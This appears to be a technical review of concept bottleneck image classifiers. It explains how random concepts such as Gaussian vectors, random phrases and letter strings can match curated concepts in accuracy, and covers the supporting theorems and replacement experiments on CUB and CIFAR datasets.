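# Semantic and random concepts in concept bottleneck models: what accuracy shows about reliance on meaning

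## How a concept bottleneck works and what counts as a random concept

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "has wings" and "black crown", and the class would be the species. Most CBMs classify images. People build them to see the reasons for a prediction. Because the prediction depends only on the concept scores, the concept names and their weights should explain it.

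That explanation is only as good as the match between the concepts' names and their scores, which can be weak. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, built classifiers for CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For concepts, they used either visual attributes suggested by the language model GPT-3 or phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. The random phrases did as well as the attributes with 512 concepts but fell far behind with 64. So a model that appears to recognise birds by their attributes can keep its accuracy when random phrases replace those attributes, provided there are enough phrases.

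### From image to class

Suppose the input is a photograph of a gull. A neural network that somebody trained beforehand, the backbone, turns it into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. This $d$ is the embedding dimension; in the experiments of Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, it is usually 512. The concept layer turns $z$ into $K$ concept scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, one for each concept on the list. $K$ is the concept budget (some papers write $k$ or $R$). The final layer, usually linear, then adds up the scores with a separate set of weights for each class $y$:

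$$\ell_y = b_y + \sum_{i=1}^{K} W_{yi}\, s_i ,$$

and the model predicts the class with the largest total.

Suppose the scores are 0.31 for "webbed feet" and 0.18 for "hooked beak", the class "gull" weights them by 4 and −1, and "hawk" weights them by −2 and 5. Without the constants $b_y$, the total for gull is 1.24 − 0.18 = 1.06 and the total for hawk is −0.62 + 0.90 = 0.28, so the model predicts "gull". The advantage of a CBM over an ordinary network is that anyone can see the reason for this prediction, which is that "webbed feet" added 1.24 to the total for gull and "hooked beak" subtracted only 0.18.

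Training the final layer doesn't use the concepts' names. It adjusts $W$ until the totals match the class labels, and it would produce the same $W$ if someone renamed "webbed feet" to an unrelated word without changing its scores. Any meaning the scores have must come from the concept layer.

### Concept layers from labels and concept layers from text

In the original design, the meaning comes from human labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image $x$ to concepts and $f$ maps concepts to a class, and they train $g$ on images that people have annotated concept by concept. They compare three training schemes:

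- Independent training fits $f$ to the true concept labels and $g$ to the same labels, separately.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

The training method affects what information the concept scores can contain. Under joint training, the class error also changes the concept scores, and as $\lambda$ falls to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose $K$ middle units are not trained to match the concepts.

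Because annotation is expensive, most later work uses post-hoc CBMs. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze a trained backbone and represent each concept as a vector $c_i$ in the backbone's $d$-dimensional space. The concept's score is the projection of the image vector $z$ onto $c_i$, $s_i = \langle z, c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$. One way to find $c_i$ still needs some labelled images, though these may come from a different dataset. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, fit a linear boundary separating the two groups, and use the vector perpendicular to that boundary as $c_i$.

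The other way needs no labelled pictures. It relies on CLIP, the model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and phrases into one shared space. Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings, and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The cosine similarity of an image vector $z$ and a text vector $t$ is

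$$\cos(z,t) = \frac{z \cdot t}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

To add "webbed feet" to a CBM, a researcher encodes the phrase and takes the cosine between its vector and each image vector. Yan and colleagues score all their attributes this way. This takes little effort, and it made the replacement experiments easy to run because the text encoder returns a vector for any string, even nonsense. The method also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP learned to match whole captions to whole pictures, so a high cosine means that the picture and phrase go together, but not necessarily that the named part is visible.

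In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) train a linear concept layer on top of any backbone so that each unit's activations across the training images follow CLIP's scores for one concept. CLIP's scores replace human annotations, and the backbone no longer has to be CLIP's own image encoder.

### Where curated concepts come from

Curated concepts are concepts that a person or an automated method chose for the task. People are the oldest source. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no bird attributes for CUB and, for grading arthritis from knee x-rays, ten clinical variables that radiologists also use to decide the grade. The bird labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label. This cleans up the labels but also gives every training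 photograph of a species the same list of concepts, so the list is close to a code for the species.

A second source is ConceptNet, an open graph of everyday knowledge. Yuksekgonul and colleagues collect everything that ConceptNet links to a class name through five relations, including what a thing has, what it is part of and what it is made of. "Cat" yields whiskers and sharp claws, and "truck" yields a bumper and a roof.

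Language models are the third source and now a very common one. Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the features that matter most in recognising each class, the things people usually see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Some of the concepts therefore describe an object's surroundings. They then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name, near-duplicates, concepts that score low across the training images, and concepts that the learned layer fails to reproduce. Wang and Paschke go further for their own model and keep the concepts most useful to a sparse classifier fitted to the class labels.

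An accuracy gap between a filtered, curated list of concepts and an unfiltered random one could come from the difference in meaning or from the filtering. The lists also differ in variety and redundancy, and sometimes the curated concepts have already passed a test against the class labels.

### Five meaningless controls

Researchers use the phrase "random concepts" for several different replacements, and each takes away something different.

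| Control | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian vectors | Words, and any role for a text encoder | Fixed directions in the backbone's space |
| Random dictionary phrases | The choice of words for the task | Real words and the text encoder |
| Letter strings | Words | The text encoder |
| Words from an unrelated field | Relevance to the task | Real words on a common theme, and the text encoder |
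| Shuffled concept labels | The link between a label and the image or class | The concept names and how often each label occurs |

Gaussian vectors are the most thoroughly random of these concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) fill the concept layer with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Wang and Paschke, in their theoretical analysis, draw vectors uniformly from the unit sphere. The two methods are equivalent for cosine scores, because a standard Gaussian vector scaled to length one is uniformly distributed on the sphere. These vectors don't correspond to any phrase, so their scores can't be right or wrong.

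For their experiments, Wang and Paschke switch to dictionary phrases. They join one to five words at random from a list of about 500,000 English words, making phrases such as "river bright stone", and store some 30,000 of these for reuse. The pool has no connection to any dataset, but among that many phrases a few will mention feathers or fur by chance, so we can say only that the phrases have no intended relation to the task.

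Letter strings close most of that gap. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 generated lowercase strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud". Even these may carry some meaning, because text encoders such as CLIP's read text in fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and some strings contain real words. For example, "hboxpfschan" contains "box". It is hard to know whether the string's vector keeps any of that word's meaning, but it would hardly help a model classify birds.

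The same team also wanted real words unrelated to the pictures, so they extracted the nouns, adjectives and verbs from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and removed those too similar in meaning to others. These words test relevance more directly than nonsense does, because the vocabulary is coherent and was presumably in the text encoder's training data. However, not all of them are legal terms. The list includes "jurisprudentes" but also "fifth", "links" and "handle", and a photograph can show a handle.

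Shuffling keeps the concept names but permutes the concept labels across the training images. The same number of images carry the label "black crown", but the label no longer depends on whether the bird has a black crown or on its species. This control suits CBMs that learn their concepts from labels and so have no text vector to swap. A concept layer trained only on shuffled labels can learn how common each concept is but not what it looks like. If the finished model still identifies species well, class information must have reached the concept scores by some other path, most obviously through the class error in joint training.

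### The linear probe and information leakage

Judging whether a CBM has lost accuracy requires knowing how much accuracy the backbone's vector $z$ could support. The usual upper reference is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on $z$ with no concepts in between. If the concept scores are a linear function of the vector, $s = Cz$, then the final layer computes $W(Cz) = (WC)z$, which is also a linear classifier on $z$ and one that training a probe could also produce. (The same holds for cosine scores when $z$ has length one.) Such a CBM can therefore never fit its training data better than the best probe, though it may occasionally be more accurate on new images. If the concept layer is non-linear, this limit is not guaranteed, but the probe is still a useful comparison. Tapli and colleagues label the probe "Oracle" in their charts, a name easily confused with the oracle classifier,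 which is a final layer that applies the correct rule from true concepts to classes.

Yan and colleagues add a tighter reference, a model with two linear layers trained directly on image vectors and $K$ unnamed units between them. Its accuracy estimates how well $K$ linear scores could do if they didn't need to have any meaning.

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that the concepts' meanings do not contain. For example, every bird in CUB has wings, so the true value of "has wings" is the same for all 200 species and cannot help tell a gull from a sparrow. But the score is a decimal number, and if it is around 0.27 for gulls and 0.24 for sparrows, the final layer can use the difference. The explanation will then show "has wings" helping to separate the two, even though both have wings.

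The scope for leakage depends on what the final layer receives. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes hard CBMs, which pass on only a 0 or 1 for each concept, from soft CBMs, which pass on the predicted probabilities. Rounding to 0 or 1 discards the extra information in the probabilities and often lowers accuracy. The first leakage experiments, in 2021, concerned models with labelled concepts. Leakage takes another form in post-hoc CBMs, because every concept score is a projection of a vector that holds far more information about the picture than the concept's name covers. Wang and Paschke give the example of a final layer that recognises cats partly through "body paint" and "doors", concepts that belong to vehicles.

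### Accuracy, correct scores and dependence on meaning

Readers of this literature can easily confuse three questions: whether the model is accurate, whether its concept scores are correct, and whether its predictions depend on what the concepts mean.

Koh and colleagues already separate task accuracy, how often $f(g(x))$ gives the right class, from concept accuracy, how well $g(x)$ matches the true concepts. For post-hoc CBMs, Schmalwasser and colleagues turn the second idea into a formal definition. They call a concept layer $\pi_\theta$ faithful if its parameters $\theta$ minimise the expected loss

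$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(z(x)),\, c)\big],$$

where $x$ is an image from the task itself, $z(x)$ its backbone vector, $c$ its true concept labels, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the mismatch between scores and labels. The class appears nowhere in this expression. A layer can therefore be far from faithful while the classifier on top of it does well, because the final layer adapts to whatever scores it receives. The standard is also relative to the backbone: if the frozen vector has lost the colour of the beak, the best available layer will still often get beak colour wrong.

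Correct scores do not settle the third question either. Every score can fall on the right side of the line between present and absent while the final layer still uses the decimals, as in the "has wings" example. Concept accuracy is then perfect, but the prediction rests partly on something the names do not describe. Conversely, if a concept layer always marks "clouds" as present when it marks "sky", some of its scores are wrong even when the final layer uses them exactly as their names suggest. A model can also depend entirely on meaning and still be inaccurate because its list lacks the concept that separates two species.

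The third question is the hardest to test. Koh and colleagues test it by intervention, replacing a mistaken concept value with the true one and checking whether the predicted class improves. That requires a true value, and a CLIP cosine for "webbed feet" has no obvious one, let alone a cosine for "yeoxs". The replacement experiment avoids this difficulty by swapping the whole list of concepts, training a new final layer on the new scores, and comparing the two accuracies. Because the final layer is new, the accuracy with random concepts measures how well a classifier can predict classes from meaningless scores, not how the model with curated concepts uses its scores.

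## Mathematical results: why random directions can carry the class information

A final layer can make good predictions from meaningless scores because it is free to add and subtract them. Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose the backbone's vector has only two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, and a linear probe chooses between two classes by the sign of $z_1 - z_2$. The probe's weight vector is then $w = (1, -1)$. Now insert a bottleneck with two arbitrary concept vectors, $c_1 = (2, 1)$ and $c_2 = (1, 1)$. The concept scores are $s_1 = 2z_1 + z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 + z_2$. Neither resembles $z_1 - z_2$, but

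$$2s_1 - 3s_2 = (4-3)\,z_1 + (2-3)\,z_2 = z_1 - z_2 .$$

Solving $2a + b = 1$ and $a + b = -1$ gives the weights 2 and −3, so a final layer with these weights makes the same decisions as the probe. For $z = (0.8, 0.3)$, the scores are 1.9 and 1.1, and the weighted total is 2(1.9) − 3(1.1) = 0.5, which equals the probe's value, 0.8 − 0.3. If somebody had named the two vectors "webbed feet" and "hooked beak", the weights would look like a reason for the prediction.

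### Copying a linear probe

The same algebra works in any number of dimensions. Stack the $K$ concept vectors as the rows of a matrix $C$, so that the scores are $s = Cz$, and let $V$ hold the probe's weight vectors, one row $v_y$ for each class $y$. A final layer $W$ gives the probe's class totals for every possible $z$ exactly when

$$WC = V .$$

Each row of $WC$ is a weighted sum of concept vectors, so a suitable $W$ exists if and only if every $v_y$ lies in the span of the concept vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). This condition does not depend on the concepts' names.

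Any $d$ linearly independent vectors span the whole $d$-dimensional space, so a final layer that uses $d$ of them can reproduce any linear probe. It can also reproduce a CBM with curated concepts if that model's concept scores are linear in $z$, because its class totals are then linear in $z$ as well. The two models would make the same prediction for every image, but the explanations based on their concepts would be entirely different.

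Two vectors must be linearly independent to span the plane. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way, so they span only a line, and no weights on them produce (1, −1). Nearly parallel vectors do span the plane, but they can require large weights. To produce (1, −1) from (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the final layer needs the weights 201 and −200. Training may stop long before it reaches weights that large, and such weights multiply any small error in the scores by about 200.

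However, a list much shorter than $d$ can be enough if its directions are well chosen. The predicted class depends only on the differences between class totals, and for ten classes the differences between the probe's weight vectors span at most nine dimensions. Even with $d = 512$, nine concept vectors that span this space could therefore reproduce all of the probe's predictions, whereas nine random vectors would almost certainly miss most of it.

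### The average error with fewer than $d$ random concepts

A short random list can lose much of $w$. If the example keeps only $c_1 = (2, 1)$ and drops $c_2$, the closest multiple of $c_1$ to $w = (1, -1)$ is (0.4, 0.2). The remainder, (0.6, −1.2), has a squared length of 1.8, compared with 2 for $w$, so $c_1$ captures only a tenth of the squared length. The average over all directions in the plane is one half.

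Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general result of this kind. They take a backbone vector $z$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and assume that $\Sigma$ is positive definite, so that $z$ varies at least a little in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the variance of $z$ along the direction in which it varies most. The entries of $C$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The target is any linear function $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, for instance the probe's total for one class. The final layer approximates it by $\tilde f(z) = a^\top Cz + \tilde b$, where $a$ holds $K$ weights and $\tilde b$ is a constant. For each draw of $C$, take the $a$ and $\tilde b$ with the smallest mean squared error over images, then average that error over the draws:

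$$E(K) = \mathbb{E}_C\Big[\min_{a,\tilde b}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[(f(z)-\tilde f(z))^2\big]\Big].$$

Their Theorem 4.1 is the bound

$$E(K) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2, & K<d,\\[2mm] 0, & K\ge d.\end{cases}$$

The bound falls linearly with the number of concepts. With $d = 512$, it is half its maximum for 256 random concepts and zero for 512. For a model with several classes, Srivastava and colleagues apply the bound to each class total and add the results.

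The proof has four steps.

1. The error is $f(z) - \tilde f(z) = (w - C^\top a)^\top z + b - \tilde b$. A suitable $\tilde b$ makes its mean zero, which leaves the variance $(w - C^\top a)^\top \Sigma\,(w - C^\top a)$.
2. No direction has a variance above $\lambda_{\max}$, so this is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w - C^\top a\rVert^2$.
3. $C^\top a$ is a weighted sum of the concept vectors. Choosing the best $a$ therefore turns $\lVert w - C^\top a\rVert^2$ into the squared distance from $w$ to their span.
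4. Gaussian vectors favour no direction, so their span is a random $K$-dimensional subspace. Averaging over such subspaces gives the same answer as fixing the subspace to the first $K$ coordinate axes and rotating $w$ at random. After a random rotation, each of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ holds $\lVert w\rVert^2/d$ of the squared length on average. The $d - K$ coordinates outside the subspace hold $(1 - K/d)\lVert w\rVert^2$ between them.

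When $K \ge d$, the concept vectors span the whole space with probability 1, and the distance is zero. (In the appendix, $\lambda_{\max}$ stands for the top eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and so appears squared. The two versions agree.)

The theorem is about the best possible final layer. It does not establish whether training will find that layer, or how many labelled images this would take.

### Random projections preserve distances

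A second line of argument starts from distances between images instead of from the probe's weights. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, concerns any finite set of $n$ points. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a random linear map into $K$ dimensions satisfies, with high probability and for every pair of points $u$ and $v$,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \;\le\; \tfrac1K\lVert Cu-Cv\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2,$$

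provided that $K$ is at least some constant times $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. If two photographs are far apart in the backbone's space, they stay far apart in the space of random concept scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues write that the required $K$ depends on the original dimension $d$ as well as on the number of points, but the standard form of the lemma has no $d$ in it.

The guarantee is weak for real datasets. One common explicit version requires $K \ge 4\ln n/(\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3)$. For 50,000 training images and a generous tolerance of 50%, $K$ must be at least 520, which is more than the 512 dimensions of the original vectors.

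This follows from requiring the guarantee to hold for all of more than a billion pairs at once. A single pair is usually distorted much less. For Gaussian concept vectors, the squared distance between two given images changes by a typical relative amount of $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 18% for $K = 64$. A classifier can still be accurate when a few pairs are badly distorted.

The same reasoning shows why a linear final layer can be enough. Give each concept the weight $c_i^\top w/K$, which is the concept's own score for the probe's weight vector, divided by $K$. The resulting total is

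$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(c_i^\top w)(c_i^\top z),$$

which equals $w^\top z$ on average over draws of the concept vectors. Its typical error is about $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt K$, or an eighth of $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert$ for 64 concepts. Again $d$ does not appear. If the probe separates two classes by a margin much wider than that, 64 random scores separate them too, and a trained final layer should do better than this untrained recipe.

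Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument from a finite set of images to all the images a backbone might receive. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that a network's activations lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A coiled wire in a room is an everyday case: the room has three dimensions, but one number, the distance along the wire, fixes any point on it. Call the surface's own dimension $m$. A theorem that they take from Baraniuk and Wakin then preserves all distances between points on the surface, up to a distortion $\varepsilon$ and with probability $1 - p$, if

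$$K = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\log(d\,V R\,\tau^{-1}\varepsilon^{-1})\,\log(p^{-1})}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the volume of the surface, $1/\tau$ bounds how sharply it bends, and $R$ measures how efficiently small patches cover it. The required number of concepts grows linearly with $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. So a few hundred random concepts might be enough for a backbone with thousands of dimensions, if $m$ is small and the surface does not bend too sharply.

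The result shows only that random directions might carry the class information, because the formula contains an unspecified constant and nobody knows $V$, $R$ or $\tau$ for a real backbone. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite earlier studies for the manifold hypothesis and caution that it may fail in some settings. The argument also doesn't match most CBMs, which have a linear final layer. Recovering a point on a curved surface from its projection generally takes a non-linear function, so Schmalwasser and colleagues refer to a "sufficiently expressive" classifier, such as a small neural network.

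### Recovering the backbone vector exactly

If the surface is flat, a linear final layer suffices and the recovery is exact. In the two-dimensional example, if every image vector is a multiple of (3, 4), the score on the single concept vector (2, 1) determines the whole image vector, even though (2, 1) captured little of $w$ before. The image vector (3, 4) has the score 10, and multiplying the score by 0.3 and 0.4 returns (3, 4). The probe's total $z_1 - z_2$ is therefore $-0.1$ times the score.

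Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that all image vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $z = Ut$, where the columns of the $d \times m$ matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $t$ is a list of $m$ numbers. The random scores are then $s = Cz = CUt$. For Gaussian concept vectors and $K \ge m$, the columns of the $K \times m$ matrix $M = CU$ are independent with probability 1. Multiplying by $M^\dagger = (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top$ therefore undoes the multiplication by $M$:

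$$t = M^\dagger s, \qquad z = U M^\dagger s .$$

The probe's class totals are $Vz = V U M^\dagger s$, so a linear final layer with $W = VUM^\dagger$ produces the same totals as the probe on every image. The construction also works if the concept layer applies an invertible function such as tanh to each score, but the final layer must then invert that function before applying $W$. It fails for hard CBMs because rounding each score to 0 or 1 loses its exact value.

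This result covers a case that Theorem 4.1 excludes, because vectors confined to a subspace do not vary in every direction. The random vectors are still Gaussian within the subspace, so the proof of Theorem 4.1 still works with $m$ in place of $d$, and the factor becomes $1 - K/m$. If the image vectors filled only 100 of the 512 dimensions, the bound for 64 random concepts would be 36% of its maximum, and 100 concepts would bring the error to zero.

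In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rely on the same fact when they build artificial data to test a measure of leakage. They generate concept scores by projecting $b$ features at random, and point out that the data still fill only $b$ dimensions when there are more than $b$ concepts.

To test how much information random scores retain, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's vector from them. Across CLIP-free and CLIP-trained backbones and images of birds, everyday objects and synthetic shapes, the reconstruction error fell steadily as they added concepts. The theory predicts this, but the error would also fall if the image vectors filled all $d$ dimensions evenly, so the result does not establish how small $m$ is. It also does not show that a trained final layer rebuilds $z$ to make a prediction.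 With ten classes, the layer outputs only ten totals, which it can compute correctly without determining all 512 numbers in $z$.

### Why 64 concepts do better than the bound suggests

For $d = 512$ and $K = 64$, the factor in Theorem 4.1 is $1 - 64/512 = 0.875$, so the bound is still 87.5% of its value with no concepts. Yet Wang and Paschke found that a CBM with 64 random phrases correctly classified about 90% of test images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck.

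The theorem still holds, because an upper bound can be far above the actual error, but the gap needs explaining. If image vectors varied equally in all 512 directions, the bound would be exact and random concepts would do badly. Suppose the vectors were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and a class label was the sign of $w^\top z$. Sixty-four random scores would capture an eighth of the squared length of $w$, and the best classifier on those scores would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So CIFAR-10 image vectors in CLIP's space must be distributed very differently.

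One difference is uneven variance. Step 2 of the proof replaces the variance in every direction with the largest one, which greatly overstates the error if most directions hardly vary. Suppose that 20 of the 512 directions have a variance of 1, the other 492 have a variance of 0.01, and the probe uses only the 20 strong ones. The final layer then has 64 adjustable weights to match 20 numbers, and the weak directions only add some noise to the scores. The remaining error is roughly a tenth of the variance of the probe's total, while the bound is still 87.5% of it. These numbers are invented, but any backbone whose class information is in a few high-variance directions will behave similarly.

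The number of classes also matters. With ten classes as distinct as cats and trucks, each image has only nine wrong classes it could be assigned to, and most of them are far away. Two hundred bird species include many that are nearly alike, so a small error in the totals can change the prediction. This fits the finding by Yan and colleagues that random phrases fell far behind on CUB with the same number of phrases, 64.

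Finally, squared error is a stricter test than classification requires, because the prediction depends only on which total is largest. If the probe's totals are 5.0 for cat and 3.0 for dog, an approximation with 4.2 and 3.8 is inaccurate but still predicts "cat". Dividing every total by ten would produce a mean squared error equal to 81% of the totals' own mean square without changing any prediction. The final layer is also trained on the class labels, not on the probe's totals, so it can produce any totals that rank the correct class highest.

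At $K = d$, by contrast, accuracy is lower than the theorem predicts. Zero error would mean matching the linear probe, which reached 94.59% on CIFAR-10, but Wang and Paschke measured 92.63% with 512 random phrases. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.2 points for both, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the weights that copy the probe exist but training does not reach them. A square random matrix is usually close to singular, meaning that some combinations of its rows nearly cancel, as (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) do when subtracted. The exact solution then needs very large weights. Wang and Paschke stop training once the validation loss levels off, which may well happen before the weights grow that large. Another possibility is that their random phrases do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

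### Random words are not random directions

Theorem 4.1 applies directly to the Gaussian vectors of Schmalwasser and colleagues. It does not apply directly to random phrases, because these pass through CLIP's text encoder, which does not spread its outputs evenly in all directions. For the same reason, Wang and Paschke's theoretical argument does not apply directly to their own experiments. They also extend the argument to hierarchical models.

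A bottleneck with $K \ge d$ concepts can copy the probe exactly as long as its text vectors span the space. Yan and colleagues conjecture that text vectors of random words are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and they correctly note that projecting an image vector onto $d$ orthogonal directions keeps all of its information. But the vectors don't have to be orthogonal. In the opening example, (2, 1) and (1, 1) are only 18 degrees apart, and a bottleneck that uses them still copies the probe exactly. The angles affect how large the weights must be, and so how easily training finds them.

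Some kinds of unevenness are nearly harmless. Text vectors may all point roughly the same way because they share a large common component. The final layer can cancel this component by giving concepts positive and negative weights that sum to zero, which uses up about one dimension. In CLIP, image vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions of the shared space, which Srivastava and colleagues, citing earlier work, call a modality gap. To the extent that the gap is a fixed offset in the image vectors, it shifts a given concept's score by the same amount for every image, and the constants $b_y$ in the final layer absorb the shift.

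Crowding is a more serious problem. If the text vectors, apart from their common component, varied mainly along a few dozen directions, hundreds of phrases would act like a few dozen concepts. Yan and colleagues tested something close to this on CUB, using phrases made of one to three random colours followed by "wings". With many concepts, these phrases did worse than random words, as expected from crowding. With few concepts, they did better. The few directions that a small set of colour phrases covers are related to birds.

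The exact factor $1 - K/d$ is therefore unproven for random phrases, because it averages over all possible subspaces and the text encoder does not produce them equally often. Phrases could do better than Gaussian vectors if text vectors tend to lie along directions in which images vary, and worse if they tend to avoid those directions. The claim about $K \ge d$ is safer because it requires only independence.

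### What remains open about curated concepts

With fewer than $d$ concepts, Theorem 4.1 describes the average random list, and a curated list could do much better. If nine curated concept vectors happened to span the nine dimensions that separate ten classes, they would match the probe. Experiments are needed to tell whether a list of bird parts from a language model comes close to this. Even if the list beats the random average, its advantage may come from the filtering it went through.

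With $d$ or more concepts, a linear final layer can match the probe using either a random list or a curated list that spans the space. If both models train well, their accuracies should be nearly the same, whether or not the curated model makes sensible use of its concepts. The mathematics shows that a model can reach high accuracy while ignoring what its concepts mean, but not that models with curated concepts do so.

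Beyond $d$, the accuracy also stops determining the weights. Add a third concept vector, (3, 2), to the opening example. The weights (2, −3, 0) still give $z_1 - z_2$, but so do (1, −4, 1):

$$1\cdot(2,1) - 4\cdot(1,1) + 1\cdot(3,2) = (1,-1).$$

In one model the third concept has no influence, and in the other it counts in favour of the class. Their predictions are identical on every image, so accuracy cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In a CBM with 1,000 concepts on a 512-dimensional backbone, the weights for each class can vary in at least 488 independent directions without changing the predictions. The final weights depend on their starting values and on any penalty applied to them during training.

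## Replacement experiments: curated and random concept sets of equal size

The mathematics does not determine how much accuracy a curated concept list gains over a random list of the same length. In replacement experiments, the gain depends heavily on the number of concepts. It also depends on factors unrelated to meaning, such as how long the final layer trains and whether anyone used the class labels to choose the concepts.

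### GPT-3 attributes against random words

Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3's attributes with random phrases on eight datasets. These include birds (CUB), flowers, food, pets, car models, 397 animal classes from the large photo collection ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The backbone was a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. The table gives the test accuracy in percent with 4 concepts and with 512.

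| Dataset | Random, 4 | GPT-3, 4 | Random, 512 | GPT-3, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Flowers | 3.33 | 28.92 | 90.20 | 90.78 |
| Food | 7.79 | 16.23 | 82.65 | 82.50 |
| Pets | 14.31 | 28.07 | 83.61 | 86.01 |
| Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

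(For flowers, food and pets, the long lists hold as many phrases as GPT-3's whole pool for that dataset, instead of 512.)

With long lists, the GPT-3 attributes beat random phrases by a median of 0.6 points, though they are slightly behind on food. Their largest lead is 2.85 points on CUB, the dataset Yan and colleagues use to argue that random phrases do as well as the attributes. With four concepts, the attributes do much better on all eight datasets. On CIFAR-10 they reach 60%, compared with 31% for random phrases and 10% for guessing.

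GPT-3's attributes may contain a lot of noise and redundancy, as Yan and colleagues infer from the near-tie at 512, but the near-tie is poor evidence for this. With 512 phrases, a random list should come close to the linear probe's accuracy, so it would nearly tie even with a flawless list whose accuracy was limited by the same probe. Better evidence of redundancy is that 32 well-chosen attributes reach 60.27% accuracy on CUB, about nine tenths of the accuracy with 512.

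Those 32 attributes came from a search that uses the class labels. The search first trains $K$ free vectors and a final layer to predict the classes, while a penalty keeps the vectors close to the distribution of CLIP's text vectors. It then replaces each free vector with the nearest unused attribute in GPT-3's pool. The four-attribute lists in the table almost certainly come from the same search. They score 12.98% on CUB, whereas eight attributes drawn uniformly from the pool score only 7.02%. The random phrases were not selected by such a search, so the four-concept comparison is partly between selected and unselected lists.

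A list of relevant concepts can give lower accuracy than a random one. CUB includes 312 attributes that people designed for describing birds. A linear classifier using CLIP's scores for these attributes reached 52.60% accuracy, compared with 65.17% for 312 attributes from GPT-3 and 64.79% for 512 random phrases. The random list is longer, but Yan and colleagues report that cutting it to 256 phrases lowers accuracy only slightly, so 312 random phrases would probably also have outperformed the human-designed list. One likely reason is that many of the human-designed attributes name the same body part in a different colour or pattern, so their text vectors are probably close together.

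### Random vectors in place of random words

Random phrases still pass through CLIP's text encoder, so the result may be peculiar to CLIP. Schmalwasser and colleagues credit Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) with showing that random projections can reach high accuracy. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine and colleagues repeated the main experiments of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They largely confirmed that a post-hoc CBM keeps the original model's accuracy and doesn't need labelled concept images, but they could not reproduce the claim that users can improve a model by editing its concept weights.

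Schmalwasser and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with concept sets of many sizes. They froze a concept layer of Gaussian vectors, each scaled to length one, and trained only a linear final layer on the scores. For CUB, they used a ResNet-18 backbone, an image network trained on ImageNet's class labels, with no text encoder. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a CLIP image encoder. For Elements, a dataset of synthetic coloured shapes, they used a small network with five convolutional layers.

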